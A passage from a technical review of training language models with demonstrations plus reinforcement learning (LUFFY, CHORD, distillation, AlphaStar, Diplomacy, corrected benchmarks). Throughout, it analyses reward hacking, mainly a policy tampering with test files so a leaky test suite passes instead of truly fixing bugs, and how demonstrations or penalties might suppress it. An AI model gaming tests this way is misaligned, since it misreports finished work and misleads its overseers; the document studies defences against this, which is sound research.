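The theorem also fits the method only loosely. It covers the weights before shaping and requires clipping, which the training runs omitted for demonstrations. Without clipping, *p* has no positive lower limit. If weights range from 0.0001 to 1, the bound is 100 times larger than with equal weights. The proof also assumes that each weight is independent of the gradient it multiplies, although both depend on the same text.

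### Learning a strategy or only its familiar parts

A strategy often depends on a few decisions. In the bug-fixing example, the teacher might begin by writing a short script that reproduces the bug. If the policy does this in 1% of attempts, it gives the token that begins this step a probability of about 0.01. Most other tokens in the demonstration, such as file names, syntax and stock phrases, are much more likely.

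The demonstration should matter most when all seven rollouts fail, which gives it an advantage of +0.875. Before shaping, however, the decisive token gets a factor of only 0.00875, while a token with probability 0.9 gets 0.79. The policy could therefore learn the teacher's phrasing and still almost never write the script. Shaping raises the decisive token's factor to about 0.07 and lowers the other token's to about 0.08.

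A simple calculation shows how much this can slow learning. In it, a policy chooses between two tokens and is trained repeatedly on a demonstration of one of them, with a constant advantage, until it picks that token half the time. With a plain imitation loss, training takes about 3 times as long from a starting probability of 0.0001 as from 0.1. With LUFFY's weight, it takes about 750 times as long without shaping and about 63 times as long with it.

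The weighting is less of an obstacle when a strategy's novelty is spread over many tokens. The policy generates a sequence of ten decisions, each with a probability of 0.5, only about once in 1,000 attempts, yet each of the ten tokens gets a substantial weight. Per-token weights therefore favour strategies that combine familiar steps in a new way over strategies that depend on one unfamiliar step.

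Exploits weaken the demonstration's influence further. If six of the seven rollouts tamper and pass, the demonstration's advantage is only 0.125. A policy like this might give the first step of an honest repair a probability of one in seven. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 0.018 before shaping. As tampering spreads, the demonstration loses influence because both its advantage and its weight shrink. This is an inference from the formulas, since Yan and colleagues did not study exploits.

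### A separate imitation loss with token weights

Zhang and colleagues keep the demonstrations out of the rollout groups, so their influence doesn't depend on an advantage. Their method, CHORD, minimises

(1 − *μ*) × RL loss + *μ* × imitation loss

where *μ* is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Each token in the imitation loss has its own weight as well. When they left these weights out, entropy rose sharply within 50 steps, which they took as a sign that unfamiliar text was disrupting the policy's habits. When they used *p* as the weight, as in LUFFY before shaping, entropy collapsed.

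CHORD's weight is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0099 at *p* = 0.01, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. LUFFY's shaped factor is also 0.09 at *p* = 0.9, so both methods greatly reduce the weight of tokens the policy already knows. For an unfamiliar token at *p* = 0.01, LUFFY increases the factor about eightfold, while CHORD keeps it low by design to protect the policy's existing behavior.

The lengths of the policy's answers show how much these choices can matter. In the mathematics experiments, the original model's answers averaged 659 tokens and the teacher's 6,132. One version of CHORD used no token weights and lowered *μ* from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. Its answers averaged 6,081 tokens, close to the teacher's. The version with token weights and a constant *μ* of 0.1 averaged 2,444 tokens, compared with 1,423 for RL alone. Yet the two versions scored within two points of each other on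 three mathematics contests. Length is only a rough sign of strategy, and the versions differed in *μ* as well as in token weights, but policies with similar scores can clearly differ greatly in what they have copied.

For preventing exploits, CHORD's weight has a serious drawback. In the two-strategy model, a plain imitation loss of weight *w* keeps the honest strategy from disappearing, because it pulls harder as the strategy becomes rarer. If the choice of strategy comes down to one token, multiplying by *p*(1 − *p*) cancels this effect. The balance point becomes

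*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)/*w*

where *q* is again the honest strategy's success rate. With *q* = 0.6, the honest strategy dies out unless *w* exceeds 0.4, and even *w* = 0.8 only holds it at 50%. CHORD's constant *μ* of 0.1 corresponds to a *w* of about 0.11. A developer whose main worry is an exploit may do better with the unweighted loss, despite the disruption.

However, the unweighted loss needs careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that a constant *μ* of 0.02 without token weights did not significantly improve on RL alone, and that 0.1 and 0.5 did worse. A schedule that lowered *μ* as rewards rose could work, but it needed heavy tuning.

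### One target for every source

Another option is an objective in which the author's probability never appears. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each text's starting probability by exp(reward/*β*). Taking logarithms gives a target for every text:

target = log *π*ref(*y*) + *r*/*β* − log *Z*

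Here *π*ref is the starting model, *r* is the reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training minimises the squared difference between the policy's log-probability of the text and this target. The same formula can be applied to demonstrations, fresh rollouts and rollouts from weeks ago. The gradient has no factor of *p*, so training initially pushes an unfamiliar demonstration as strongly as a familiar text with the same reward on the same problem.

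The target itself stays tied to the starting model. With *β* = 0.1, for example, on a problem that the starting model never solves, the target probability of a correct demonstration is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times its starting probability. For a text of 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.368 each, this only requires raising the typical token probability to 0.372. No single demonstration has to become likely, though a new strategy can spread further if many successful texts push in the same direction.

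Like any objective based on reward alone, the formula doesn't favour a repair over an exploit that gets the same reward. However, a developer could include exploits that an audit caught among the demonstrations and give those exploits a reward of zero. The loss would then make them less likely. Cheng and colleagues did this with wrong mathematics answers and got the best scores when one third of the demonstrations were incorrect.

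To estimate *Z*, the method must sample answers from the starting model before training. The main experiments used 24 answers per problem for this, out of a total budget of 40. Even then, the estimate can be poor. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 79% chance that all 24 answers fail, which makes *Z* too small and the targets too high.

Cheng and colleagues point out that only the target for each text is independent of its author. The mix of texts in the data still determines how much each source counts, so the weighting problem remains in another form. The developer now sets each source's weight by choosing the data instead of using the importance-weight formula.

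The shared target alone brought no clear gain. With the same correct demonstrations and no reuse of old rollouts, its average accuracy was 42.37%, compared with 42.24% for SFT-then-RL. It solved slightly fewer problems at least once in 32 attempts (63.34% against 64.02%). The improvements came from the extra data that the target makes usable, mainly old rollouts but also wrong answers and samples from the starting model.

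### Teacher and student write together

Wang and colleagues change the demonstration itself so that it is closer to what the student would write. Their method applies only when all eight rollouts for a problem fail. The student and a teacher that can see an expert solution then write another attempt together, one token at a time.

At each step, the method lists the teacher's most likely tokens and keeps those that are also among the student's top 50. It starts with a short teacher list and lengthens it, up to 20 tokens, until the shared tokens cover at least 80% of the student's probability. It then samples from the shared tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities. If they never reach 80%, it samples from the student alone. An attempt that passes the checker replaces one of the failed rollouts.

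The method constructs the sampling probabilities itself, so the exact ratio for each token is known. At the start of an update, the ratio equals the share of the student's probability that falls on the shared tokens, which is always between 0.8 and 1. The average ratio rose from about 0.91 to 0.94 during training. The product over a whole text would still be too small to be useful, at around 10⁻²⁷ for 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.94. Wang and colleagues do not claim an unbiased correction. Tokens outside the shared set also contribute nothing.

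In mathematics, joint writing produced a correct solution for roughly 80% of the problems that a 4-billion-parameter student had failed every time, and for 76% with an 8-billion-parameter student. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, it produced a successful attempt for 36% of such tasks. The smaller student averaged 37.2% across four mathematics benchmarks with joint writing, 33.8% when the teacher wrote the replacement attempts alone, and 32.7% with GRPO. This supports the idea that an attempt's compatibility with the student matters as well as its correctness.

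But the 80% rule severely limits steering. The teacher can't block a token to which the student gives more than 20% probability, because the remaining tokens would cover less than 80%. The rule also prevents any token's probability from rising by more than a quarter in one step. If a student opens the test file 99% of the time and the source file 1% of the time, joint writing can raise the chance of opening the source file to 1.25% at most. The method is better suited to removing unlikely mistakes from an approach the student already favours than to replacing that approach.

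It also requires a shared tokenizer and a second model during generation. The average training step took 43.6 minutes instead of 28.3, but the share of rollout groups with a usable learning signal rose from 57.2% to 91.9%.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own rollouts. The method needs no importance weight because none of the text is off-policy, but the student can only learn from what it writes.

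Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether this kind of training lets a student solve new problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately with two teachers, then tested the original model and both trained students on problems from three years of the AIME mathematics contest. The trained students solved problems more reliably, but after extra sampling and manual checks, they had solved none that the original model couldn't. The original model solved 73 problems at least once and the trained students solved 65 and 63, though this drop may mean little because the original model got extra attempts at some problems.

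In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined tokens that teachers favoured and students neglected. The student's median probability for these tokens was about 0.0002, and 95.5% of them had less than a 1% chance of appearing in four rollouts. Distillation would give such a token a large positive score, but the token almost never appears. LUFFY has another form of this difficulty, since unfamiliar tokens appear in its data but get tiny weights.

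Distillation looks more promising for discouraging a strategy the student already uses. If the student gives a test-tampering command a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the command's score (the teacher's log-probability minus the student's) is about −13. But penalties this strong can make training unstable. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the 1% of tokens with the most negative scores supplied nearly half of the gradient.

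### When the teacher has to judge unfamiliar text

A teacher's scores are useful only if the teacher scores reliably on text it would never have written. In one of Cui and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the trained student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers hit the limit only 2.1% of the time, and none were severely repetitive. Yet even before training, the teacher had given its highest scores to the student's longest and most repetitive answers, so the training worked as designed when it made such answers more common.

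According to Yu and colleagues, this can happen because a phrase becomes easier to predict the more often it has already appeared in a text. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between teacher and student by a factor of 63. When given the beginning of a loop, the teacher continued it in 93% of cases. The two models then agree almost perfectly on each next token, even though the answer as a whole is worthless. During training, the share of rollouts with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

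This may limit how well a teacher can discourage exploits. A teacher that would never start tampering may give the first tampering command a very low score. But once the student has edited a test file, further edits may look like a natural continuation, and the penalty could shrink. The experiments studied repetition, so how far this applies to tampering is unknown.

There are several remedies for the collapse. When Cui and colleagues ignored answers that reached the length limit, average accuracy on four contests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. A student that had already been through SFT did not collapse and reached 16.4%, though it was also stronger to begin with. Demonstrations before distillation may therefore help by keeping the student's answers within the range that the teacher can judge.

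Yu and colleagues limit the size of negative scores and train directly on the teacher's most likely tokens, so the student no longer has to sample them first. On one pair of models, accuracy rose from 6.9% to about 20%, and the average answer shrank from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. The limit stabilises training but also weakens the penalty for tampering, because the tampering command's score changes from −13 to about −2.

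Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, instead let the teacher influence the rollouts. They sample from a blend proportional to

student probability^(1 − *η*) × teacher probability^*η*

where *η* sets the teacher's share. If the student chooses an honest repair 1% of the time and the teacher 99%, an equal blend chooses it half the time, so it can expose the student to a strategy that joint writing would barely make more likely. With a 4-billion-parameter student, the method raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 28.5% to 35.4% and shortened answers by 41%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the gain was only about 1.5 points.

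Running both models at every step would be slow, so Chen and colleagues train an additional model to imitate the blend. Because the rollouts are then no longer the student's own, they need importance weights again. In the example, the correct weight for the text after the honest choice would be 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Chen and colleagues use only the ratio for the preceding token and clip it at both ends. This keeps the weight from falling too close to zero, but it makes the correction biased again.

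## Evidence from games and robotics

Researchers combined demonstrations with RL in games and robotics years before doing so with language models. Strategies are easier to see in games and robotics because people can watch which units an agent builds or how a robot hand grips a hammer. Most of these projects had rewards that accurately measured the intended goal, so they are better evidence on whether demonstrations change an agent's behaviour than on whether demonstrations prevent exploits.

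### AlphaStar and the penalty for leaving human play

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent that placed above 99.8% of the game's ranked human players.

One of the main problems in DeepMind's AlphaStar project, which trained agents to play StarCraft II, was getting the agent to discover new strategies. If an agent has learned to fight with ground units, its first clumsy attempts with air units will lose games, so RL discourages air units before the agent has learned to use them. DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* describes a vicious circle in which a neglected strategy looks worse and worse compared with the one the agent practises.

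AlphaStar began with supervised training on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It was then penalized throughout RL training for KL divergence from this imitation policy. In some games, the agent also earned extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game, such as the first 20 buildings and units a player had made.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data in a smaller set-up with one map and one of the game's three races. They measured playing strength with Elo ratings, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores zero.

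| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human build orders | 1,540 |

RL that only started from human play gained 84 rating points over imitation alone, and adding the penalty gained another 380. This is strong evidence that keeping demonstrations involved during RL improves performance, but the ratings don't show which strategies the agents used. The test opponents also included agents trained to follow specific human strategies, which probably favoured agents that knew human play.

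The final agent did more than copy people. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, described its strategies and style as "entirely its own", and another professional thought it had developed its own strategies. The penalty seems to have kept human strategies available for the agent to build on, while leaving it free to depart from them.

AlphaStar's interface gave it some abilities that people lack, such as selecting any set of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the human data. Their evidence is a statement by a professional player who co-wrote the paper. The human data is a plausible explanation, but testing it would require a comparison with an agent trained on the same interface without that data.

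### Diplomacy and human conventions

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support order must match the attack exactly. In the *no-press* version players can't talk, so allies have to guess each other's plans, and experienced players have conventions for this.

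In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) used human games only as a starting point for RL. They trained an agent on those games, then continued with self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that self-play led to a breakdown in cooperation.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained its agent, DORA, without human data. Playing alone against six copies of an earlier agent built on human data, DORA scored about 11%, where an equally good player would score one seventh, or 14.3%. The earlier agent scored only 1.1% when it played alone against six copies of DORA. Two DORA agents trained from different random seeds also did badly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. Each run had apparently settled on conventions that worked among its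 own copies. The reward encouraged coordination but didn't determine which conventions the agents would use.

Jacob and colleagues kept an agent close to human conventions by having it maximise

expected reward − *λ* × KL(agent's policy ‖ human policy)

where the human policy is an imitation model. The best policy has the same form as the KL-penalised policy for language models, with *λ* in place of *β* and the human policy as the starting point. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.05 more. With *λ* = 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15% of the time. With *λ* = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. So *λ* determines how large an advantage has to be to override human habit.

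A method called piKL applies the penalty when the agent searches for its next move, not during RL. At *λ* = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that model. At *λ* = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than search without a penalty. In chess, a related method raised the imitation model's accuracy at predicting moves by players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3% and made the model much stronger. An agent can therefore become stronger and more human-like at the same time, presumably because good human players also plan ahead.

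*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the penalty to RL. Its agent, Diplodocus, trained by self-play while anchored to a fixed human policy. Diplodocus assumed that other players' *λ* values ranged from high, for those who closely imitated human play, to low, for those who mostly pursued reward. It chose its own moves with a low *λ*.

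Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent.

| Agent | Human data during RL | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, with higher *λ* values | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, with a wider range of *λ* values | 26% |
| BRBot | Imitation model plays the opponents | 23% |
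| DORA | None | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't settle whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot, but both clearly did better than DORA. Three expert players also reviewed anonymised games. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another very weak. One complained that DORA attacked too many players at once and played as if they wouldn't turn against it.

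BRBot trained to beat imitations of human players, with no penalty for unusual play. Bakhtin and colleagues note that an agent trained this way can overfit to the imitation model, which makes bad moves that real people are less likely to make. This resembles reward hacking, except that the agent exploits a flawed model of people instead of a leaky test suite. A penalty based on human data discourages unusual behaviour, but using that data to build the training environment may give the agent something to exploit.

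Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked how well the agents predicted human moves during training. An agent that started from human play but trained without a penalty for departing from it drifted away, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves well. This fits the prediction that steering fades when the imitation term is removed.

### A robot hand and a single Atari demonstration

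Rajeswaran and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, taught a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door, use a hammer, turn a pen and move a ball. They first trained policies to imitate about 25 human demonstrations per task, then added an imitation term during RL, with a weight that shrank over time. Policies trained by reward alone could learn some tasks if the researchers added rewards for intermediate progress, but their movements often looked awkward. Policies trained with demonstrations looked much more natural and worked better when conditions changed.

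Naturalness is partly a matter of judgement, but the change of strategy is visible, and it lasted as the imitation term faded. Under the two-strategy model, it may have lasted because a human-like grip already completes the task, so replacing it would earn little extra reward. A task where a different strategy earned more reward than the human one would have been a harder test.

Salimans and Chen (2018) provide a counter-case in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, a player has to make many precise moves before scoring any points. The agent first practised from a point near the end of a recorded human game. Each time it could match the demonstrator's score, the researchers moved its starting point a little earlier, until it was playing from the beginning. They rewarded the agent only for its game score, not for copying the demonstrator's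 actions.

The agent reached 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration, partly by picking up more diamonds. It also learned to make a key reappear, apparently without having seen this in the demonstration. Salimans and Chen attributed the key's reappearance to a flaw in the emulator, although it may be an intended feature of the game. If it was a flaw, the agent found an exploit despite starting from honest play. Prefix guidance in language models likewise doesn't prevent a model from finding exploits after an honest start.

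### When the penalty defends bad guesses

A penalty for leaving the demonstrated policy can do harm where that policy is unreliable. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this in simulated robots. A robot policy typically outputs an average action and a spread around it. The KL penalty then includes the term

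(difference between the average actions)² / (2*σ*²)

where *σ* is the spread of the demonstrated policy. Reducing *σ* from 0.5 to 0.05 makes this term 100 times larger.

A policy fitted to demonstrations can reasonably have a small spread of actions near those demonstrations if the expert acted consistently there. In unfamiliar situations the spread should be large, because the policy has no data on what to do. Rudner and colleagues found that when the policy was a neural network, its spread instead collapsed towards zero away from the data. The penalty for departing from the policy then pulled the agent strongly towards actions that were only guesses.

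To test whether the spread caused the problem, they took a policy that achieved 60% of the best performance, kept its average actions fixed, and changed only the spread. Smaller spreads slowed learning or prevented it. Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as situations become less like the demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations of opening a door, it reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps. When they then compared several estimates of the spread using identical average actions, agents succeeded at most 20% of the time with neural-network estimates and nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process.

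### How a good starting policy disappears

Some robot-learning methods lose a demonstrated policy soon after RL begins. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) explain in *XQCfD* why this happens in *actor-critic* methods, which use one network as the policy and another, the critic, to estimate the future reward of each action. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. If the policy starts from demonstrations but the critic starts from random values, the policy adapts to meaningless ratings and can lose its skill before the critic has learned to rate the demonstrated actions highly. On one set of tasks, other methods then needed 100,000 to 1 million steps to recover.

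Here the agent abandons a strategy for one that earns less reward, unlike cases where reinforcement learning replaces an honest strategy with an exploit that earns more.

XQCfD trains the critic on the demonstrations before RL starts and penalises KL divergence from the imitation policy during RL. It also uses a policy network whose predictions become broad in unfamiliar situations, which addresses the problem Rudner and colleagues found. Across 11 simulated manipulation tasks, the agent unlearned little when RL began.

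Replacing the KL penalty with a standard term that encourages varied actions led to complete unlearning on 6 of the 11 tasks, even though the method draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations. Song and colleagues' theory of hybrid RL also recommends keeping demonstrations in the data, but that was not enough to preserve the policy on those six tasks. On the other five, imitation had a low success rate to begin with, so there was less to unlearn.

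The penalty limits how much RL can improve on a weak demonstrated policy. In the experiments by Palenicek and colleagues, a lower penalty weight caused a larger drop at the start of RL but allowed more improvement later. On the hardest task, stacking three blocks, XQCfD was the only method that ever succeeded, but it improved on imitation by only 10%.

*Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (Pshikhachev, Egorov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method in which the teacher's influence fades by itself. The method stores demonstrations alongside the agent's own attempts, and the agent learns from a stored action only if that action led to more reward than the agent currently expects. Once the agent performs as well as the teacher, it starts to ignore the demonstrations. This helps it surpass a mediocre teacher. But if the reward is faulty, the demonstrations would also stop influencing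 the agent once it found an exploit that got more reward than they did, much as in LUFFY.

### What carries over to language models

A language model's strategy is harder to observe than a game-playing agent's. In StarCraft, researchers can count the units an agent builds, and in Diplomacy they can compare an agent's orders with those of human players. A language model's attempts are free-form text, so researchers have to sort them into strategies before counting or comparing them.

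The rewards are a more important difference. The developers wanted their agent to win at StarCraft, and human conventions help an agent win at Diplomacy when its partners are people, so demonstrations and reward mostly favored the same behavior. With a leaky test suite they conflict, because a model can earn more reward by abandoning honest play.

The benefit of a constant KL penalty may therefore not extend to exploits. In the earlier example, honest repair passes 60% of the time, tampering always passes and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The best policy under that penalty tampers in about 36% of attempts if the reference policy tampers in 1%, and in about 0.5% if the reference policy tampers in 0.01%. So a penalty can work well, but only if the demonstrations have already made the exploit extremely rare.

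The two technical failures apply only partly to language models. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids what XQCfD identifies as the main cause of unlearning, though methods that train a critic could still be affected. A language model's penalty depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio, so it grows much more slowly than the robot penalty when the reference policy is overconfident. But a model fitted to a few demonstrations may be confidently wrong on unfamiliar tasks, and the penalty would then discourage it from correcting its mistakes.

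## Benchmark comparisons of mixed and two-stage training

Most comparisons of mixed-policy training with SFT-then-RL measure language models' accuracy in mathematics. Several papers from 2025 reported higher scores for mixed methods, but software bugs had weakened many of their SFT baselines. With the bugs fixed, SFT-then-RL scored higher in mathematics than all five mixed methods in the main comparison.

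### The shared test bed

Many of these comparisons use the student model, training problems and tests that Yan and colleagues chose for LUFFY. The student is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The training set has about 46,000 problems, each with a solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Yan and colleagues started with a dataset of 94,000 problems and removed solutions that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens.

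The comparisons use six benchmarks. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC come from school mathematics contests, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench contain contest-style problems, and Minerva contains university-level technical problems. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six accuracies.

Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so one AIME problem changes the overall score by 0.56 points, as much as about 17 MATH-500 problems. Researchers usually sample 32 answers to each AIME problem, which reduces sampling noise, but the result still depends on 30 problems, so half-point differences between methods mean little.

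### LUFFY's reported gain

LUFFY, which puts one demonstration and seven rollouts in each group, averaged 50.1. Its headline gain of 6.4 points was over the best of four earlier RL methods, whose developers had used other training problems. Yan and colleagues also ran several alternatives on their own training set:

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.0 | 15.4 |
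| RL without demonstrations | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT alone | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| RL with an added imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT-then-RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

The last column averages three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. When trained on the same problems, LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher in mathematics than RL without demonstrations, but only 1.9 points higher than SFT-then-RL.

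LUFFY had other apparent advantages over SFT-then-RL. It used 59% as much computing time, largely because the SFT-trained model wrote very long answers during RL, and it scored 13 points higher in other subjects. Yan and colleagues concluded that SFT had taught the model to imitate the teacher rigidly and superficially, while the model trained with LUFFY had learned more selectively.

The LUFFY experiments also included Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that is weaker at mathematics. On a set of hard problems, its reward fell to zero in RL without demonstrations but rose steadily with LUFFY.

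### Four other ways to combine the signals

**ReLIFT** alternates between RL and SFT. During RL it collects the problems the policy does badly on, then runs SFT on demonstrations for those problems.

**SRFT** combines an imitation loss with LUFFY-style groups and adjusts its loss weights according to the policy's entropy. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight of the imitation loss as 0.5 × exp(−entropy), which falls from 0.5 when the policy is completely predictable to about 0.18 at an entropy of 1. Over the same range, the weight on the policy's own correct answers rises from 0.1 to about 0.27.

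**Prefix-RFT** uses prefix guidance and also imitates the teacher's tokens, but only the roughly one-fifth where the policy's entropy was highest.

**HPT** chooses between imitation and reinforcement learning for each problem. If the average reward of the rollouts is at or below a threshold, the policy imitates the demonstration. Otherwise it learns from its own rollouts with GRPO. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) notes that the threshold for Qwen models is zero, so one success switches off imitation for that problem.

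### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

In April 2026, a team in Switzerland re-examined these results and traced the weak SFT scores to two bugs in widely used training software.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch of examples is too large to process at once, the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. If the developer had moved the optimizer to the computer's main processor to save graphics memory, DeepSpeed dropped the intermediate micro-batches, so each update used only part of its batch. Training still ran without an error. The bug also affected TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, three popular packages that use DeepSpeed.

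Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces a command from LUFFY's documentation that runs SFT with this option turned on. The command sets a batch size of 64 and runs on eight processors that each handle one example at a time, so each processor goes through eight micro-batches per update. Losing the intermediate ones would discard most of the data.

The other bug, in OpenRLHF, weighted the losses from different mini-batches incorrectly and had a smaller effect. Once the Swiss team fixed both bugs, the SFT scores agreed with those from verl, an independently written package.

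Both bugs were in general SFT software, not in the code for mixed methods, so they lowered only the baseline scores. The Prefix-RFT paper took its SFT scores from the LUFFY paper. The SRFT paper used its own SFT baseline, but with a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers. The Swiss team could not confirm the exact SFT settings for ReLIFT and HPT, and assumed that the bugs had affected those papers' baselines too.

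### The corrected scores

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT-then-RL, corrected | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, as reproduced | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 (SRFT) | 21.5 (HPT) |

The Qwen scores average all six benchmarks. The Llama scores leave out AIME 2025, because some of the papers did not report it.

With SFT corrected, LUFFY's 1.9-point lead over SFT-then-RL on Qwen became a 10.7-point deficit. Corrected SFT alone also beat LUFFY. The apparent damage to other subjects largely disappeared, and SFT-then-RL averaged 59.9 on them, compared with 44.8 in the LUFFY paper.

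SFT-then-RL can also use less computation. With a higher learning rate and 50 steps of RL instead of 500, it averaged 55.6 in mathematics. That run, including SFT, took about 55% as much computation as LUFFY.

The Swiss team's explanation is that a mixed method has to teach basic skills and refine them at the same time. Early in training most rollouts fail, so RL has little to learn from, and the demonstrations make up only part of each update. On Llama, LUFFY and ReLIFT never exceeded a 30% training reward in 500 steps, while SFT-then-RL started its RL stage at about 60%. This explanation is plausible for the Llama results, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

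### How secure is the correction?

The Swiss team trained only two models, both on mathematics problems alone, and ran each of its reproductions of mixed methods only once. SRFT still scored higher than SFT-then-RL in other subjects, 62.5 against 59.9. The Llama scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from the original papers, which formatted their prompts differently.

Different formatting or an unlucky run probably doesn't explain the whole 22-point gap on Llama. The 3.8-point gap between SFT-then-RL and SRFT on Qwen is less certain, because LUFFY's scores varied by the same amount across experiments by three teams using the same model and training data (50.1, 48.4 and 46.3).

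*SRFT* reports an average accuracy of 59.1% on five benchmarks, which is not directly comparable to the corrected 57.0% average on six. A score of about 24% on the sixth benchmark would lower the *SRFT* average to the 53.2% in the Swiss comparison.

Ding and colleagues had already found an advantage for SFT-then-RL in December 2025, using different data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, and estimated the highest score each recipe could reach. The estimates were 78.1 for SFT-then-RL, 76.9 for SFT alone, 74.3 for RL alone and 72.7 for LUFFY, the best mixed method. Their tests included easier problems, so these scores are not comparable with those above.

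SFT had 889,000 demonstrations in this experiment, while the mixed methods had about 37,000. Ding and colleagues justify the difference by noting that the mixed runs stopped improving or became unstable before finishing one pass through the smaller set. The result therefore favours SFT-then-RL when demonstrations are plentiful, but is weaker evidence about which method to use when they are scarce.

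On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, SFT-then-RL scored 68.7, compared with 12.2 for HPT and 8.5 for LUFFY. SFT alone scored 67.1, so RL added little. Mixed methods had one advantage on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where HPT and LUFFY improved faster for the same amount of computation. Most of the favourable results for mixed methods come from that model, which was already strong in mathematics.

### Mixed training after an SFT stage

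A developer could combine the two recipes by training the policy with SFT first and still including demonstrations during RL. The Swiss team did not test this but noted that it might bring further gains.

Ding and colleagues also tested the mixed methods on a model that had finished training on their large SFT dataset. Ordinary RL gave better results than the mixed methods there, and SRFT training was unstable.

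Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Imitation*, got a more mixed result after a much smaller SFT stage. They used about a third of their 8,500 problems for SFT and the rest for RL, and gave every method the same SFT stage. SGPO, in the last column, is their own method. The scores average four mathematics benchmarks:

| Student | SFT-then-RL | HPT | LUFFY | SGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
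| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.9 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.2 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 27.6 |

HPT and LUFFY scored about a point higher with the two weaker students and up to a point lower with the strongest. Demonstrations during RL may help more when the policy still fails often. But SFT alone had raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score only from 42.2 to 42.7. After a stronger SFT stage, demonstrations during RL might add less.

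SGPO turns each teacher solution into a short description of the problem type, the approach and the general steps, with no calculations or answer, rather than training the policy to copy the solution. The policy makes eight attempts without the description and four with it. SGPO then takes a correct guided attempt and trains the policy to give similar next-token probabilities without the description. Removing this step lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 52.1 to 49.9.

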